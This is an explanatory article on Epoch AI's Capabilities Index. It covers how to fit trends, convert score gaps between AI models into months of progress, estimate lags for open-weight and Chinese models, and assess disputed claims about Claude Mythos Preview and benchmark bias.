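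Curves with more parameters can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so the researchers judged each curve by its predictions. For the ECI, they first fitted the curves only to models released up to June 2024 and measured their prediction error on models released in the following six months. They then added the next model, refitted the curves and tested them again, repeating these steps until the data ran out. This procedure is called expanding-window cross-validation.

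They also varied which models they included. One version used only models that set records, another used the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and two used the best available score on each day. The broad conclusions were the same in all four versions.

On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. The pair of separate lines predicted best across those three, with a one-off jump and then growth two to three times as fast for reasoning models. Several other curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI says it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

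The pair of lines also benefited from hindsight, which cross-validation doesn't remove. The researchers chose the split in 2026, when they already knew that reasoning models had raised scores. A forecaster in June 2024 wouldn't have known to draw a second line, or when to start it. The test shows that the split describes the past well, but this method wouldn't predict a similar change in the future.

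WeirdML V2 was the exception, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. The benchmark allows models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. The data also include only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much for abilities that are harder to check. A slope of 14 points a year may therefore be too high for forecasting, say, the quality of legal advice.

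The choice between a line and a curve matters most for long forecasts. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's results, found that four trend shapes fit the data equally well but gave different forecasts. The 95% range for when the time horizon reaches 125 years of human work is June 2031 to October 2033 with a straight line and July 2028 to March 2032 with a quadratic curve.

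Converting a gap between two recent models into months is less demanding, because both scores are within the range of the data. But a curve's slope changes over time, so 7.5 points would convert to fewer months in 2026 than in 2025. A straight line has a constant slope, which is a good practical reason to use one as long as it fits the period in question.

### How far a new model can be from the line

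Even if the pace of progress stays constant, new models will score somewhat above or below the trend line. Epoch AI therefore publishes a 90% prediction band, a range that should contain the next record-setting model's score nine times out of ten. The band accounts for uncertainty about the line and the usual scatter of models around it.

To calculate it, the researchers refit the line in each of the index's 500 bootstrap samples. Each sample then gives a probability that a new frontier model released on date t would score below a value y, and they average these probabilities:

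P(score below y on date t) = average over samples of F((y − a − b × t) ÷ s)

- a and b are the intercept and slope of the line in that sample.
- s is the typical distance between models and the line in that sample.
- F is the cumulative Student t-distribution, which resembles the normal distribution but has fatter tails, to allow for estimating the scatter from only a few models.

The band covers the scores at which this probability is between 5% and 95%. On 9 June 2026, when Fable 5 came out, the line was at 161.95 and the band ran from 158.9 to 166.9. At 14.2 points a year, the bottom of the band is about 2.6 months of progress below the line and the top is about 4.2 months above it. Fable 5 scored half a point above the line, well inside the band. Leaving it out of the fit would lower the line on that date by less than 0.2 points.

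A score inside the band is no evidence of a departure from the trend, because ordinary scatter and errors in the scores could put a new frontier model three months ahead of the line. A score above the band is some evidence, but one new frontier model in 20 should land there even at a constant pace. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 13 lands above the band is about 49%. A forecaster who waits for a surprising model and then tests only that one will therefore report departures too often.

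The band also widens as the line extends further past the data. It is 8 points wide in June 2026 and 10 points wide in January 2027, when it runs from 166.2 to 176.4. The band applies only to models that set records. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model, scored 143.6 in May 2026, far below the band, but that is not evidence about whether the frontier was slowing down.

### The frontier since June 2026

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 came within 1.5 points of Fable 5's record but did not beat it. On 13 August 2026 the trend line reached 164.5, so the best public score was 2 points below it.

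This was not a sign of a slowdown. The frontier rises in steps and the line follows scores on the dates of new records, so the frontier is usually below the line just before the next record. In November 2025, the day before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, it was nearly 4 points below.

Stronger models followed in the autumn. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported a score of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On 23 October, Epoch AI listed these scores:

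| Model | Developer | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google DeepMind | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

The September line, extended to 22 October, reaches 167.2, with a band from 163.7 to 173.1. The two leaders were nearly 2 points above the line and well inside the band. These models are a fairer test of the trend than Fable 5 because none of them was used to fit it.

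However, the October scores come from a later version of the index than the September trend line. GPT-6 Astra's score had risen by 3 points since Lee's report and Fable 5.1's by 2. Scores near the top had already drifted upward over the summer, when Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro both gained more than a point between June, when ProPakistani reported them at 161 and 160, and the September data. A refit that raises the strongest models' scores also makes the trend line steeper, so comparing October scores with the September line would exaggerate the new models' lead. GPT-6 Astra's first score of 166 would put it almost exactly on the line in late September. These revisions are about as large as the apparent lead over the trend, so the October scores don't show that the frontier had moved ahead of it.

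The lead changed again in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that those two models top the ECI. Because Epoch AI switched to the Bayesian method, comparing new scores with the trend requires a new line. Without a refit, the September line reaches 168.9 on 5 December, so a model released then would need a score of about 169 to be on trend.

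## Three ways to calculate the months, with worked examples

A forecaster with two scores and a reference trend can divide the gap by the trend's slope, measure how far each model is from the trend line, or look up when the frontier first reached the weaker model's score. The examples below use the September 2026 data and, unless otherwise stated, the reasoning-model slope of 14.2 points a year, or 1.183 points a month.

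### Dividing the gap by the slope

1. Subtract the older model's score from the newer model's score.
2. Divide the yearly slope by 12 to get points per month.
3. Divide the gap by the points per month.
4. Count the calendar months between the two releases, for comparison.

Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and scores 154.98. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June and scores 162.48. The gap is 7.50 points. At 1.183 points a month, that is 7.50 ÷ 1.183 = 6.3 months of progress in 4.1 calendar months. At the older slope of 6.4 points a year, the same gap is 14 months of progress.

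The ratio of 6.3 to 4.1 does not show that AI was progressing at about 1.6 times the usual pace, because this ratio can take almost any value when two releases are close together. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 came out only 12 days before Fable 5 and scores 157.73, so the step between them is 4.75 points, or four months of progress in less than half a month. That is ten times the usual pace, but only because Anthropic released a much stronger model soon after a weaker one.

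### Measuring the distance from trend

1. Find the value of the trend line on the model's release date.
2. Subtract that value from the model's score.
3. Divide the difference by the points per month. A positive result is the number of months ahead of trend, and a negative one is the number of months behind.

In Epoch AI's data, the trend line was at 157.14 when Opus 4.6 came out. Opus 4.6 scored 2.16 points below the line, which put it 1.8 months behind trend. The line was at 161.95 when Fable 5 came out. Fable 5 scored 0.53 points above it, which put it about half a month ahead.

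The same answers can be expressed as dates. The trend line reached Opus 4.6's score around 12 December 2025, nearly two months before the model's release, and Fable 5's score around 22 June 2026, about two weeks after that model's release. If the trend were curved, the two versions would give slightly different answers, because the slope would change between the release date and the date the curve reached the score. The version with dates would then be better because it doesn't require a single slope.

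### How the two results fit together

From 12 December to 22 June is 6.3 months, the same answer as dividing the gap by the slope. This is no accident. For any two models measured against the same straight line:

months of progress = months elapsed + change in months ahead of trend

This is because the 7.50 points combine two changes. The line rose 4.81 points in the 4.07 months between the two release dates. The other 2.69 points are there because the earlier model was 2.16 points below the line and the later model was 0.53 above it. At the line's rate of increase, those 2.69 points equal 2.27 months, so the total is 6.34 months.

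"Six months of progress in four" therefore means that Fable 5's position relative to the trend was about two months better than Opus 4.6's had been. Most of that improvement comes from the low starting point. Opus 4.6 did not lead the index even on its release day, because OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, which scores 156.22, on the same day. Measured from GPT-5.3 Codex, Fable 5 represents 5.3 months of progress in the same 4.1 months. A company that was behind the frontier will therefore report more months of progress than the frontier made if it compares its new model only with its own previous one.

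### From a single figure to a range

The gap and the slope are both estimates. If their errors are independent and fairly small, their percentage errors combine like this:

margin on months ÷ months = √((margin on gap ÷ gap)² + (margin on slope ÷ slope)²)

If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 90% margin on the gap between Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 is 3.6 points, or 48% of the gap. An ordinary least-squares fit to the 13 record-setting reasoning models gives a slope of 14.2 ± 1.1 points a year at 90% confidence, a margin of about 8%. Combining the two margins gives a margin of 49% on the estimate in months, or 3.1 months, so the range is 3.3 to 9.4 months.

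The range is narrower if the errors in the two scores are correlated:

| Correlation between the score errors | Margin on the gap | 90% range in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 points | 3.3 to 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 points | 3.9 to 8.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.1 points | 4.5 to 8.2 |

The elapsed time, 4.1 months, is within the range in the first two rows. So unless the correlation is high, the scores are consistent with Anthropic having made an ordinary four months of progress in that time.

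Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the scores. Even if we knew the slope exactly, the range in the first row would still be 3.3 to 9.4 when rounded to one decimal place. The slope matters more for large gaps, because its percentage error applies to the whole figure. An 8% error is about half a month on a gap of six months and almost two months on a gap of two years.

A common shortcut makes the 90% range too wide. It divides the smallest plausible gap by the steepest plausible slope to get the low end, and the largest gap by the shallowest slope to get the high end. In the first row this gives 3.1 to 10.2 months, but the answer reaches either end only if both errors are large and push it the same way.

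The ±1.1 covers only the scatter of the 13 models around their line, not the effect of choosing different models. Fitting the line to all 18 models that led the index gives 6.6 months for the Opus-to-Fable gap, and fitting it only to the leaders since GPT-5 gives 5.4. Because the choice of models is a decision rather than a random error, reporting such alternatives separately is clearer than including them in the error bars.

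The formula also treats the gap and the slope as unrelated, although Fable 5, the last model in the fit, affects both. If its score is too high, the gap is too large and the line is too steep, so the two errors partly cancel in the division. The bootstrap samples account for this because Epoch AI refits the line in each one. A forecaster can divide each sample's gap by its slope and take the middle 90% of the results. The refits cover errors in the scores but not the scatter around the line, so the forecaster also has to draw a random slope error for each sample.

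A model's distance from the trend line is just as uncertain. Even if the line were exactly right, the 90% interval for Fable 5's score would put the model anywhere from 2.2 months behind trend to 3.2 months ahead. The same calculation puts Opus 4.6 between 0.5 and 3.2 months behind, so it was probably below the line, while Fable 5 could have been on either side.

### A gap that spans a change of pace

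Both calculations so far need one slope that suits the whole period. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and scores 126.2, and GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and scores 150.0. The gap is 23.8 points and the elapsed time is 29 months. No slope in use gives 29 months:

| Conversion | Months |
|---|---|
| Calendar time between the releases | 28.8 |
| Gap divided by 14.2 points a year | 20.1 |
| Gap divided by 6.4 points a year | 44.6 |
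| Separate line for each model | 22.8 |

The recent slope gives too few months because the frontier was rising more slowly for most of the period. Extending the reasoning line back to March 2023 puts it at about 116, which would make GPT-4 almost nine months ahead of it. The identity still balances (28.8 months elapsed minus the lost lead gives 20.1), but that lead is over a trend that began 18 months after GPT-4 came out. The older slope gives too many months because the frontier rose faster once the reasoning trend began. If the non-reasoning line were extended forward, GPT-5 would be almost 22 months ahead of it.

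The last row compares each model with the trend line for its own period. The non-reasoning line reached GPT-4's score in September 2023, and the reasoning line reached GPT-5's in early August 2025. This seems the fairest of the three conversions, but it counts the trend's 4.7-point jump in September 2024 as no time at all. The jump has no natural length in months, and would count as four months at 14.2 points a year or almost nine at 6.4.

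A slope of 9.9 points a year would give 29 months, but only because 9.9 is the gap divided by the elapsed time, so using it would mean assuming the answer. For a pair like this, it is probably most informative to report that the frontier gained 23.8 points in 29 months, and that the same gain would take about 20 months at the recent pace.

### Matching dates

The third calculation gives the trailing model's lag. It needs no slope, so it works across a change of pace.

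1. Note the trailing model's score and release date.
2. List the models that set records on the index, in order of release.
3. Find the earliest one that scored at least as high as the trailing model.
4. Count the months from that model's release to the trailing model's release.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out on 24 April 2026 and scores 149.2. The first model to score at least that high was GPT-5, which raised the record from o3-pro's 147.5 to 150.0 on 7 August 2025, so V4 Pro's lag is 8.5 months. V4 Pro was 12.5 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, the leader at the time, and dividing that gap by the slope gives 10.5 months of progress.

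CAISI also matched V4 Pro to GPT-5 to get its eight-month lag, but it used a different scale, on which a 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro is 460 points behind GPT-5.5 on that scale. There is no simple way to compare 460 points with 12.5 ECI points, but the two lags can be compared directly, and they agree. This is the main practical advantage of matching dates.

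The main drawback is that the frontier moves in steps, so a tiny change in a score can change the match. Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025 and scores 149.97, just below GPT-5's 150.00, so its lag is 3.6 months. With a score of 150.1, it would have matched GPT-5 Pro instead, for a lag of 1.6 months. With 150.3, it would have matched Gemini 3 Pro, released six days earlier. The 90% interval for Opus 4.5's score runs from 148.0 to 152.7, which includes all three scores. A lag should therefore come with a range, which the forecaster can get by repeating the match in each bootstrap sample.

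*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), works through several ways to smooth out the steps in the lag estimate for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 16 July 2026. Kimi K3 scored between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Matching it to GPT-5.4 Pro, the stronger of the two, gives a lag of 4.4 months, and matching it to GPT-5.3 Codex gives 5.3 months. Interpolating between the two release dates in proportion to the scores also gives 5.3 months to one decimal place, because Kimi K3's score was close to that of GPT-5.3 Codex.

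scaling01 prefers to fit one line to the best American models and another to the best Chinese ones, then measure the horizontal distance between them. That gave 6.1 months. Lines show whether a lag is growing or shrinking and don't depend on which company happened to release a model in a given week. However, they also average away a sudden improvement, and since Kimi K3 was unusually strong for a Chinese model, the 6.1 months describes the Chinese trend better than it describes Kimi K3.

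The calculation used a preliminary score of 155.5 for Kimi K3. By September, Epoch AI listed the model at 157.3, still between the same two neighbouring models, so the range stayed at 4.4 to 5.3 months. The interpolated lag changed to about 4.9 months. The choice of index made a much bigger difference. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 found a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months for the same model.

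All these lags measure past progress, so forecasting when the trailing side will reach the leader's present score requires an assumption about future progress. scaling01 extended the trend line for Chinese models and estimated that they would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced it, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. That estimate also depends on an assumed score for Mythos Preview, because the public index has no official score for it.

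### Why an 8-point gap became a four-month lag

The four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models went with an average gap of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which converts to 6.8 months at 14.2 points a year. (This is approximate, because the gap comes from an earlier version of the index than the slope.)

The difference comes mostly from what counts as catching up. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. They compared the two models within each bootstrap sample and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. An open model that lost to a closed one in 94 out of 100 samples still counted as having caught up.

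Under a stricter rule that requires the open model's central score to be higher, the lag grows from four months to six. So the 5% rule explains about two of the nearly three months between the published lag and the result of the division. Rounding could explain much of the rest, since a gap of 7.5 points would round to 8 but equals 6.3 months. The two calculations may also differ because one follows the frontier's actual steps and the other assumes a steady rise.

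The 5% rule is a reasonable way to estimate how recently the leading model had no statistically clear lead. But it makes the lag depend on the quality of the data. If Epoch AI had fewer benchmark results for the open models, their scores would be less certain, they would win more of the samples by chance, and the lag would shrink even though the models were no better. Six months is the better guide to past delays for someone who wants to know when an open model will probably match today's closed ones. Both figures may be too low if open models do better on public benchmarks than on private ones.

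Other measures of the same lag use different rules. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser and an advocate of open models, fitted trends to METR's time horizons and found a lag of 4.4 months. In Mozilla's fits, the time horizon doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both rates held, the lag would shrink by about 0.4 months every month, so the 4.4-month figure would soon be out of date. The gap may be wider in some fields. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, matched the best open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, to the closed frontier on an index of cybersecurity benchmarks.

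### The lag between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI also used date matching to compare Chinese and American models, with data from 2023 to December 2025. For each day, the researchers took the best Chinese model's score and counted the time since the leading American model last had the same score or a lower one. They treated scores within one point as equal. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from 4 to 14 months.

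Measured this way, a lag grows by one day every day until the trailing side releases a better model, and then it drops. The longest lag, 14 months, is the time from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to when a Chinese model matched it in May 2024. An average over all days includes these waits, so it will be higher than an average over only the days when Chinese companies released their best models, which is when news reports usually compare the two countries.

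The one-point tolerance can also change the result. In the September 2026 data, the first Chinese model within a point of GPT-4 is Alibaba's Qwen2-72B, from June 2024, which would make the longest lag almost 15 months.

The seven-month lag for Chinese models and the four-month lag for open models cover different periods and use different definitions of a tie, so subtracting one from the other does not show how far China was behind the open frontier. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and by 2026 they made up most of that frontier. An earlier Epoch AI estimate put the open-weight lag at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, nearly the same period as the Chinese figure. Part of the difference between three and seven months is real, because Meta's Llama models, which were open but American, were ahead of the Chinese ones for some of that time. Measuring how much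 would require calculating both lags with the same rule and the same version of the index.

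## The disputed case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and offered it only to selected organizations. Most outsiders could not run benchmarks on it, and the public ECI had no official score for it. Forecasters worked mainly from Anthropic's own figures and reached very different answers:

| Calculation | Result |
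|---|---|
| Highest slope ratio on the AECI, times two months | 8.6 months of progress in two |
| AECI gap to Opus 4.6, divided by the slope of Anthropic's own trend | about 6 months of progress in two |
| Distance above Anthropic's own trend on the AECI | 5.1 months ahead |
| Estimated public ECI score, compared with the trend for all companies | 1 to 2 months ahead |

The first figure is probably too high. The other three can all be right, because they measure different things or use different reference trends.

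### What Anthropic published

In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic used the AECI to check whether its progress had sped up. It used each Claude model's highest-scoring settings and left out models that didn't beat all earlier ones. The remaining scores rose along a nearly straight line until Mythos Preview, which scored well above that line.

Anthropic wanted to know whether AI had begun to speed up the company's research enough to cross a threshold in its safety policy. A steady rate of progress would have been reassuring, because it would have meant that AI had not accelerated progress. The rate increased, so Anthropic had to look for the cause, and it attributed the gains to human research.

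The error bar for Mythos Preview was wide because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic calculated the error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. This shows how much the score depends on individual benchmarks, but not whether the whole set suits Claude models. Anthropic called the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It also found that the size of the bend varied significantly with changes to the data or the method.

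Anthropic expressed the change of pace as a slope ratio, the later rate divided by the earlier one. It placed the breakpoint at each of the three preceding models in turn and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. A forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, gives the slopes behind the two extremes:

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
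| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The rate before the breakpoint is almost the same in both rows, so nearly all the difference comes from the rate after it.

### Why a recent breakpoint gives an unstable ratio

Suppose the model at the breakpoint is exactly on the trend line and the newest model is some months ahead of it. Since the breakpoint, scores have risen by as much as the line normally rises in the months elapsed plus the months ahead. Dividing that total by the months elapsed gives:

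slope ratio = 1 + months ahead of trend ÷ months since the breakpoint

A model five months ahead of trend therefore produces a ratio of 3.5 if the breakpoint was two months earlier, 2.1 if it was 4.4 months earlier (as with Opus 4.5), and 1.4 if it was a year earlier. The jump is the same size each time, but an earlier breakpoint spreads it over a longer period. Anthropic's two ratios follow roughly this pattern.

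When the breakpoint is at Opus 4.6, only Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview determine the later slope, so an error in either score changes it a lot. *Over eight months of progress in two* reads their scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161. A rise of 8 points in 61 days is 48 points a year, or three times the earlier rate. That ratio would be 1.9 if the true gap were 3 points smaller and 4.2 if it were 3 points larger.

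The ratio also depends heavily on the date assigned to the new model, which is debatable for a model that never had an ordinary release:

| Date assigned to Mythos Preview | Points per year after Opus 4.6 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February, when Anthropic staff began using an early version widely | 154 | 9.8 |
| 7 April, when Anthropic announced it | 48 | 3.0 |
| 9 June, when Anthropic released its successor to the public | 24 | 1.5 |

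By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a break in April 2024 and compares about two years of progress on each side. Even with that much data, the ratio was quite uncertain.

### Eight months or six

The figure of over eight months uses the highest ratio. Two months at 4.28 times the usual pace is 8.6 months of progress. But a rate of 67.4 points a year would add about 11 points in two months, while the chart shows a gain of about 8. According to the post, this mismatch may be due to an error in its reading of the chart.

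Dividing the gap by the earlier slope gives 8 ÷ 15.7 × 12 = 6.1 months. This is the better estimate because it starts from the measured gap and doesn't depend on the date assigned to Mythos Preview. However, each point of error in reading the gap from the chart changes the estimate by about three weeks.

The first chart also had a scaling error. abstatisticalconsulting, who extracted the scores from the chart, points out that Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had set the newer one, rather than the original, to 130. The newer version was more capable, so this would have stretched the scale if GPT-5 remained at 150.

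Anthropic corrected the error nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. On the new chart, Opus 4.6 scores about 152 and Mythos Preview about 159, so the gap is about 7 points instead of 8. The slope of the trend through Opus 4.6 also fell, from 15.7 to 13.6 points a year. The gap and the slope shrank by almost the same proportion, so the estimate hardly changes: 7 ÷ 13.6 × 12 = 6.2 months. Dividing the old gap by the new slope would give 7.1 months.

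A passage from the Opus 4.7 system card, quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*, compares both new models with a line through eight earlier Claude models. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, which at 13.6 points a year is 5.1 months ahead of trend. Opus 4.6 was about one point above the same line, or 0.9 months ahead, so the lead over the trend grew by 4.2 months in the two months between the models. Adding those two months gives 6.2 months of progress, which agrees with the figure of six months.

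Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, less than a month ahead of trend. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi took this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger. That is plausible, but Opus 4.7 came out too soon to show whether Mythos Preview had sped up Anthropic's later work.

### Anthropic's trend or everyone's

All the AECI figures above compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. To compare it with other companies' models, the technology writer Ramez Naam converted its AECI score to the public scale, getting about 161. Zvi reports in *Claude Mythos #3* that Naam concluded Mythos Preview broke Anthropic's trend but not the industry's. Claude models had been well behind OpenAI's on the index, and Mythos Preview was now narrowly ahead.

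In Epoch AI's September data, the trend line for all companies was at 159.5 on 7 April 2026. A score of 161 would be 1.5 points above it, or 1.3 months ahead. Opus 4.6 had been 1.8 months behind the same line. This supports Naam's explanation, because much of the jump brought Anthropic up to a line that other companies' models had already reached.

The break in Anthropic's own trend remains after the conversion. A straight-line formula stretches or shifts all the scores in the same way, so Mythos Preview stays just as many months ahead of the earlier Claude models. The conversion also uses Anthropic's own AECI scores, so it is not independent evidence of the model's ability. The converted score may be slightly too high. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports hearing that Naam had not fully corrected for the scaling error.

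Another analysis, *How good is Mythos?*, tried to estimate the public score directly. It put the benchmark results that Anthropic had published for Mythos Preview through Epoch AI's code and compared the answers with a conversion from the AECI:

| Method | Estimated ECI score | Months ahead of trend | Uncertainty range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results on benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | about 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
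| The same, with SWE-bench Pro replacing SWE-bench Verified and a few other benchmarks added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion from the AECI | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The first two estimates are more useful than another conversion because they don't rely on Anthropic's unpublished benchmarks, though they still rely on Anthropic's own test results. The second is also sensitive to the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro. Leaving it out would lower the score by 0.9 points, equivalent to about three weeks of progress.

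*How good is Mythos?* adds that even a lead of one or two months could come from inconsistent dates. Other models on the trend are dated from their general release, while Mythos Preview is dated from its announcement. Dating it from a general release instead would cut its lead by one month for each month of delay after the announcement.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputed that Naam's analysis was meaningful. Zvi thought it was meaningful but still preferred to compare Claude models with each other. If earlier Claude models scored poorly on the ECI because of particular weaknesses, Mythos Preview probably has the same weaknesses. If a Claude model stops underperforming despite those weaknesses, that should change expectations about future Claude models.

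This argument is good when forecasting Anthropic's next model. But the trend for all companies is the right one for forecasting when AI in general will reach some level, because one company catching up doesn't advance the frontier.

Todd also asked which index to trust. Todd's best guess was that the AECI contains more coding and agentic tasks (those in which a model works through many steps with tools), while mathematics has more influence on the highest scores on the public index. Todd would therefore watch the AECI more closely for signs that AI was starting to speed up its own development. But Todd considered Mythos Preview a single data point that might be a fluke or just reflect Anthropic catching up.

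### Evidence from Fable 5

Epoch AI later measured Claude Fable 5, a close relative of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 is the general-use version of Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic released both in June 2026. On the AECI, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 modestly above Mythos Preview and about as far above the old company trend as Mythos Preview had been. On the public ECI, Fable 5 was only about half a month ahead of the trend for all companies.

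The two indexes therefore still disagreed after Epoch AI had an official score to work with. Their results can be broken down using the score of about 161 that Zvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, gives for Fable on the AECI:

| | AECI, Anthropic's trend | Public ECI, all companies' trend |
|---|---|---|
| Position of Opus 4.6 | 0.9 months ahead | 1.8 months behind |
| Progress from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |
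| Time between the releases | 4.1 months | 4.1 months |
| Position of Fable 5 | 4.8 months ahead | 0.4 months ahead |

(The last row uses unrounded numbers.)

The two estimates for Fable 5 differ by a little over four months. About 2.8 of those months come from where Opus 4.6 started relative to each trend. The other 1.6 come from a larger gap between the models on the AECI than on the public index. So Naam's explanation accounts for most of the disagreement, but probably not all. The rest may come from the choice of benchmarks, although the AECI column depends on approximate scores and assumes that Anthropic didn't rescale the index again between system cards.

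Fable 5's score also helps narrow the estimate for Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was slightly weaker than Fable 5, its public score was probably no higher than Fable 5's 162.5. A score of 162.5 in early April would have been 2.5 months ahead of trend, and that upper limit is consistent with the earlier estimates of one to two months. A five-month lead would require a score of about 165.4, close to the top of Fable 5's 90% interval, so it is possible but unlikely.

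### Seven months ahead in cybersecurity

A model can be close to the trend in general ability and far above it in one field. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) applied a modified version of the ECI method to about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On the resulting Cyber-ECI, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released just over two weeks after Mythos Preview, was three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

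Mythos Preview's lead was four months larger than GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5 had about half a month longer to reach its score. Mythos Preview was therefore about three and a half months of progress ahead of GPT-5.5 in this field.

Earlier comparisons had found almost no difference. *How good is Mythos?* fitted a separate trend to each of several cybersecurity tests and took the median of the results. It estimated that Mythos Preview was 0.75 months ahead of trend and GPT-5.5 was 1.36 months ahead. Even the 90th percentile for Mythos Preview, 2.6 months, was below the lower bound of Epoch AI's later interval.

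One reason is that some testers had used an early checkpoint, a version of the model saved before training was complete. Epoch AI found that this checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5 in cybersecurity. The version that Anthropic gave to its partners in April was much stronger, and the assessment changed when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it. *How good is Mythos?* had found Mythos Preview almost exactly on trend on Microsoft's benchmark, but that benchmark had been run on the early checkpoint.

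Saturation also hid the difference between the models. On the benchmark CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. *How good is Mythos?* treated this small gap as the strongest evidence against a large jump. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, partly because its instructions don't make clear which answers count. If so, two models of very different ability could both score a little over 80%. Newer, less saturated benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, clearly separated the models.

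The later estimate is more reliable because it distinguishes the two versions of Mythos Preview and includes these harder tests. It is still imprecise, with an interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI had to take some scores from charts and others from the companies' own reports. It also had to leave out one result in Mythos Preview's favor because the AI Security Institute did not publish the average progress that the index requires. In that test, the April version completed the institute's hardest simulated network in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten.

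The seven-month figure applies mainly to exploiting known weaknesses in software, because that is what most of the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for discovering weaknesses in source code. Companies that used Mythos Preview reported far more weaknesses than before, but they had also sharply increased their spending on looking for them, so the reports can't be converted into months of progress.

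## Correcting for biased and changing benchmarks

Harder tests and a later version of the model raised Mythos Preview's estimated lead in cybersecurity from less than a month to seven months. Benchmark bias, a systematic difference between a model's measured score and the ability the benchmark should measure, can change other estimates too. On the public ECI, each point of bias in a gap shifts the estimated lead by 0.85 months, assuming a rate of 14.2 points a year.

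An inflated score makes the estimated gap in months too large if it belongs to the newer or leading model, and too small if it belongs to the older or trailing one. If every developer's scores become more inflated each year, the index gap between two models released at the same time may still be right, but the reference trend will be too steep, so the gap will convert into too few months.

### Training towards public tests

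Some answers to public benchmark questions end up in training data by accident, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also read the questions and train a model on many tasks of the same kind. Both raise the model's score more than its general ability. Epoch AI mentions some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively, so the gap between open and closed models may be wider than their ECI scores indicate.

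Suppose DeepSeek's V4 Pro scores two points too high on the ECI. Dividing its gap to the leader by the slope then understates its lag by 1.7 months. Matching dates gives a similar error. With a score of 147.2 instead of 149.2, V4 Pro would match OpenAI's o3-pro, from June 2025, instead of GPT-5, and its lag would be 10.5 months instead of 8.5.

The usual sign of this bias is a model that does much better on public tests than on private ones in the same subject. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6. CAISI tested both models and got these results:

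| Benchmark | Subject | Claude Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 92% | 97% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 91% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software | 79% | 74% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 63% | 46% |

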